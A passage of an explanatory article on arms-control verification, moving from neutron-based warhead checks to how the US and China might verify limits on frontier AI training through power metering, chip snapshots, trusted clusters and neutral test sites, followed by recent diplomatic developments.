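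They also calculated what would happen with ten objects if the host faked nine and prepared nine matching sets of detectors. The inspector's random choice would match everything up one time in ten. If the test also missed 10 per cent of mismatches, the host would escape with probability

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

Repeating the test would reduce this further. But cubes are much simpler than warheads, and Philippe and colleagues say the method needs more work with nuclear materials and other neutron energies. The method also protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest. An inspector who sees a total of 115 learns how the fake differs from the real warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

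In another experiment, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host hides the secret by putting an extra piece of material of unknown thickness in the beam with the warhead. The inspector measures the two together and can work out their combined mass, which gives an upper limit for the warhead's. With one or two kilograms of plutonium in the extra piece, that limit is too loose to be useful.

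### Who can trust the device?

The inspector must be sure that an inspection device isn't rigged to give a passing result, and the host must be sure that it won't leak the host's secrets. Each wants to examine the device in private, but whoever has it last could tamper with it. A host that accepted equipment from the inspector would take the same risk that UNSCOM took with its camera system.

Random choice helps here too. The host could supply ten identical devices, and the inspector could pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to pull apart. If the host had rigged only one, there would be a 10 per cent chance that the inspector used it. But if the host had rigged all ten the same way, the inspector would have to find the tampering. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that nobody can fully rule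 out malicious changes to a chip, even with full access to it. The inspector also can't take home the device that measured the warhead, because it may still contain secrets.

This problem remains unsolved for electronic information barriers. The bubble detectors avoid part of it because they contain no electronics, but both sides still have to trust the neutron source, the seals on the containers and the reference warhead. The host also has to keep the inspector from seeing the preloads.

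Philippe and d'Errico propose a sensor that the inspector makes and the host can check. It is a vial of gel with droplets and millions of tiny spheres scattered through it at random. A laser beam shone through the gel produces a complicated pattern of light, which changes if neutrons create bubbles. Before the visit, the inspector privately records the patterns for many positions and angles of the laser. Afterwards, the inspector picks some of those positions, and the host measures the patterns with its own equipment. The host can't fake the patterns because it doesn't know which positions the inspector will choose and there are about 25 million billion possibilities. The host can also destroy a few randomly chosen vials to check that they contain nothing but gel.

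With this sensor, neither side has to trust the other's electronics to read the result. But it shows only whether the kind of uranium or plutonium used in bombs is present. It could confirm that a container leaving a dismantlement site held none, but it couldn't tell a real warhead from a lump of plutonium in a warhead's casing.

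## Could rival states inspect each other's AI without handing it over?

The United States and China could probably count each other's large AI computing sites today without revealing much. Checking what the chips there are doing is much harder. Researchers have worked out ways to do this without showing the inspector a model, much as the neutron test hides a warhead's design, but most of the equipment is unfinished.

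### Two conditions for a deal

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often both gain by agreeing to limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because inspections have to meet two conditions at once. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth trying (the transparency requirement), and what they learn must not help their own government so much that it would rather attack or build more weapons than keep to the deal (the security requirement).

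Without the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the first condition is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The right-hand side measures the temptation to cheat. *λ* is the chance that secret cheating succeeds within a given period, *G* is the gain from success compared with getting caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the most the other side could offer as a reward for keeping to the deal. The bracketed term is the chance that the cheater loses this reward, either because the cheating succeeds and everyone finds out, or because monitoring catches it first, which happens with probability *τ*.

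Suppose *S* is 100, *G* is 600 and *k* is 5, in any unit of value. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, monitoring has to catch it at least 50 per cent of the time. If the chance is 15 per cent, that minimum rises to 82 per cent. The security requirement sets a maximum for *τ*, because closer monitoring also reveals more secrets. If the maximum is below the minimum, no deal is possible.

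Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

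According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or hard to distinguish from civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. AI looks difficult on both counts. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a military model at night, and the building may also hold the model's weights, the training recipe and customers' data. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology, and AI has many.

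Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state whose cheating succeeds will reveal its new power in order to bargain with it. A government with a secret model that excels at hacking might prefer to keep quiet, so monitoring would have to catch even more.

### How AI compares with centrifuges

| | Uranium centrifuges | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a copier needs | Designs, special materials, suppliers and a factory | The weight files and enough chips |
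| How soon a copy is useful | After years of manufacturing | Almost at once |
| How quickly the operator can switch to forbidden work | Slowly enough for inspectors to arrive within two hours and see it | In minutes |
| Traces left behind | Uranium particles that can last for years | None, unless somebody keeps records |
| Power needed to break the rules within a year | Roughly 100 kilowatts for one bomb's worth of uranium | Over 100 megawatts for a very large training run |
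| How to check without seeing the design | Weigh and sample the uranium | Run a test and release only the score |

A leak would do more damage with AI than with nuclear technology. Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges after A. Q. Khan brought home the designs. Someone who copied a model's weights could have it running within days, given enough chips. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the copying.

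How quickly software can change matters more for some rules than for others. A frontier training run lasts months, so even monthly visits would overlap with it. But a developer might remove a model's refusals in an afternoon between visits.

AI's heavy electricity use helps inspectors find data centres. A centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year can use less power than a large supermarket, which is why governments have been able to hide such plants. A data centre that uses a thousand times as much needs heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, and satellites can see both. But while the naval treaty limited battleships themselves, a data centre would usually be legal, so inspectors would have to find out what it was computing.

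### What the proposals would reveal

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of earlier treaties, suggests that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. Unrestricted access would have the same problem as the American missile proposal of the early 1980s, so most of the recent proposals are designed to show inspectors as little as possible.

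*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from RAND, gives the most detailed overview of how states could inspect each other's AI. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would have to confirm that a country's declared models came from the declared training, that the models have the properties the agreement requires, that known data centres did no other work, and that no data centres are hidden. A country that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so perfecting one achieves little if another is easy to evade.

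| Method | What a foreign inspector would learn | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and metering power | The location and size of each site, and when it is busy | Suitable sensors and good estimates of how much power a given job should use |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the work matches the records | Secure computers for the check, and ways to spot data and code made to fool it |
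| Tapping the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Taps that both sides trust, and a reliable way to analyse the traffic |
| Chips that report their own use | Which programs the chips ran | Secure designs built into leading chips |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Whatever insiders reveal | Little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work |

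Power meters reveal the least about a model, though they would let a rival see when a big training run started and stopped. Meter readings alone can't distinguish permitted from forbidden work, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-running the declared work to check what it was. The readings are then used to check whether all the declared work adds up to what the site could have done.

Cable taps and self-reporting chips could reveal much more about how a site uses its chips. During training, the traffic between chips includes activations and updates to the weights, so a rigged tap could leak most of what a thief wants. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet each tap and that the data be analysed confidentially.

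Self-reporting chips would use secure enclaves and similar features. Baker and colleagues think these chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But untrusted suppliers are a severe problem, because China would have to trust reports from chips designed in America, and the United States would have to trust reports from Huawei's. Countries might also need to replace existing chips that aren't secure enough.

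### Re-running part of the work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps enough records to prove which training run produced each snapshot, and governments track chip sales so that nobody can secretly stockpile large numbers of chips. The snapshots can reveal forbidden training after it has stopped, just as uranium particles in a centrifuge plant can reveal past enrichment.

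Inspectors might not need to check many chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 80,000 of them for an undeclared run. If each of those chips holds a snapshot from that run, an inspector who picks *n* chips at random finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ

With 36 chips, this is about 95 per cent. The inspector could compare fingerprints of the snapshots with the declared runs without seeing any weights. The method works only if the chips save accurate snapshots and the inspector can pick from all of the country's chips.

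The developer also has to show that a declared run happened as described. One way is to repeat small parts of it on a trusted cluster, a group of computers that both countries guard:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, together with the code and data it used in between. It gives the inspector a fingerprint of each.
2. After training, the inspector picks some intervals at random.
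3. The developer loads the first checkpoint, code and data for each chosen interval onto the trusted cluster.
4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The inspector learns only whether they match, and the cluster erases its memory.

If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In a run with 10,000 intervals, this means repeating only 0.6 per cent of the work.

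An exact match may not be possible, because chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a cheat could try to hide something in them. A developer could also design code or data to pass the test while doing something else. Baker and colleagues list both problems as topics for further research.

The trusted cluster is the riskiest part of the scheme, because it briefly holds the weights, the code and part of the training data. It should stay in the developer's country, without an outside network connection. The inspectors would need to examine the hardware and guard it jointly to be sure the host hadn't rigged it to report a match.

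### Testing at a neutral site

Two rivals could also send their models to a data centre in a third country. Neutral staff would run agreed tests on each model and tell both governments whether it passed. The rivals wouldn't see each other's weights, and neither would control the computers.

Coe and Vaynman say that in principle a neutral monitor could remove the conflict between transparency and security, because it could see everything and report only whether a state had complied. But each side would have to trust the monitor to expose cheating and keep secrets. American spying through the UN commission in Iraq shows how hard it is to keep secrets. A site that held two superpowers' best models would be an extremely attractive target for every intelligence service, including their own.

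A neutral test also covers only the models that a country submits. A government could submit a weaker model and withhold its strongest. Inspectors would have to match the submitted model's fingerprint to a declared training run, then use the other methods to check for undeclared runs.

Sending neutral staff to a secure site in each developer's country would be safer. The weights would stay where they were, and a dishonest staff member would have to smuggle them past the host's guards. The result would be harder to trust because the host controls the building, but that seems acceptable if the main danger is a leak.

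### A limit on training size

Suppose two rivals agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations (individual additions and multiplications). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also uses a limit on training computation as its main example. According to the report, a rule based on evidence that a model is safe would be preferable, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss one in detail.

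One of the rivals declares a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the site can carry out

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations

The site could therefore break the limit within a year. The host says that it used 6 × 10²⁶ operations for training and the remaining 6.6 × 10²⁶ to answer customers' questions. The inspectors need some facts to check this, but not all of them:

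| Who has to see it? | Information |
|---|---|
| The foreign inspectors | Site locations, chip types and numbers, power use, total operations in each run, and fingerprints of the records |
| The trusted cluster, but no foreign inspector | Checkpoints, code and data for the chosen intervals, and a sample of customers' questions |
| Nobody outside the host country | The rest of the weights and data, the reasons behind the training recipe, and plans for later models |

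The total number of operations reveals less than it might seem. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens of training text

A total of 6 × 10²⁶ operations could come from training a model with a trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens. The rival learns how much computation the host used but not how the host divided it between model size and training data.

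To break the limit at this site, the host would have to disguise at least 4 × 10²⁶ operations of training as customer service. That is about 61 per cent of the operations declared as customer service, so five random checks would miss the violation less than 1 per cent of the time, if each check reliably detects disguised training. Large violations at a single known site are therefore fairly easy to catch.

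Inspection is harder when the host has many sites. If the power meters can be wrong by 10 per cent, one site could hide about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations a year, far below the limit. Ten such sites could together hide 1.26 × 10²⁷, enough for a forbidden run if the host could spread the work between them. Inspectors of large uranium plants have the same difficulty with small measurement errors.

A hidden site would bypass all of these checks. Finishing a forbidden run in a year would take about 79,000 chips, which would use about 110 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. That much power use is hard to conceal. A government that could wait three years would need only about 26,000 chips and 37 megawatts, comparable to a large factory. The scheme therefore depends more on tracking chip sales and on insiders reporting the site when a government is willing to wait longer.

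Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every year, after three years a developer needs only an eighth as much. A hidden site with about 10,000 chips could then train in one year a model that would once have taken the full 10²⁷ operations. The two countries would have to lower the limit regularly, and they might disagree about how fast methods were improving, since each would keep its best methods secret.

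A leak could defeat the agreement even if every country obeyed it, because the agreement limits how much a country may train but not whether it may run a stolen model. A country that copied its rival's weights from the trusted cluster would have a frontier model without using any of its own training allowance, and could then spend that allowance on improving the stolen model. A treaty that limits training would therefore need separate rules against theft.

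The inspections would also have military risks. A rival probably already knows where the big data centres are, but an inspector who walks round the power supply and cooling equipment learns which parts to sabotage or bomb. The host could keep inspectors away from those areas, as nuclear plants do under managed access, and let them read sealed meters instead.

In theory, then, some level of openness meets both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions for this particular rule. But it depends on a cluster that both sides trust, and nobody has shown that such a cluster would satisfy two hostile governments.

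### Reasons for doubt

The technology for this isn't ready. Baker and colleagues say they could outline a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, by Perrigo (2026), reported that a small group of engineers was working on the technology in August. On 1 December, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville) (2026), concluded that the tools still weren't ready to deploy. David, who says he isn't an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

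Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on people to need much less preparation. They argue that six largely separate layers of checks would reinforce one another, and the arithmetic is encouraging. If each layer had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would have a 95 per cent chance:

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95

If the three layers that rely on people were independent, together they would have a 78 per cent chance of detecting a violation without the other layers. But whistleblowing, interviews and much spying all depend on insiders who are willing to talk or bad at lying. A loyal, well-chosen team could defeat all three at once, so the true figure is probably lower.

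Inspection can also fail over details that look minor. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings about AI with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three. Unable to agree, they gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that still allowed tests underground, where violations were hardest to detect from abroad.

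The equivalent for AI might be a treaty that limits only what satellites can see, such as the number of very large data centres. It would be easy to verify and would reveal few secrets, but it would leave a lot of dangerous work unrestricted. Baker and colleagues admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when a country runs it on a scale too small for most of their methods to detect.

Better inspections would not remove the political obstacle to a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A common ceiling, such as 10²⁷ operations, would at least let the country that is behind catch up, which makes it fairer to China but probably harder for Washington to accept.

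The MIRI report, which assumes strong political will on both sides, acknowledges that the United States might not need a treaty if it could keep its lead through export controls and very strong protection for model weights. That would avoid the risk of leaks through foreign inspectors, but each country would have to guess about the other's most dangerous models. American companies' record on distillation also suggests that a lead is hard to protect.

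The best reply to sceptics is that inspections don't have to be perfect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, they have to make cheating not worth the risk, and the minimum *τ* for this is less than 1. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a similar lesson from nuclear treaties. He warns against planning only for the worst case, and recommends starting the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and setting up an exchange between verification experts.

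This is good advice, because political opportunities can be brief. Baker and colleagues point out that enemies cooperated fairly quickly after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments that wanted a deal after an AI disaster would have little use for equipment five years from completion. A trial with an old, harmless model would cost little and would show whether American and Chinese engineers could agree on a trusted cluster.

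### What governments have proposed

American and Chinese researchers have started to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. The governments have mainly agreed to talk. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, though the White House called the subject "super intelligence" rather than AI, the term Beijing used, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

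Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would be very hard to verify because a weapons system that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting in a place no government would show a rival.

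In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked member countries to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year.

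The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He left the hardest questions to negotiators, including who would employ the evaluators, whether they could enter a data centre, and what they could take away. States would find it far easier to let foreign officials test a model through an interface than to give them a right to its weights. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China to accept either arrangement.
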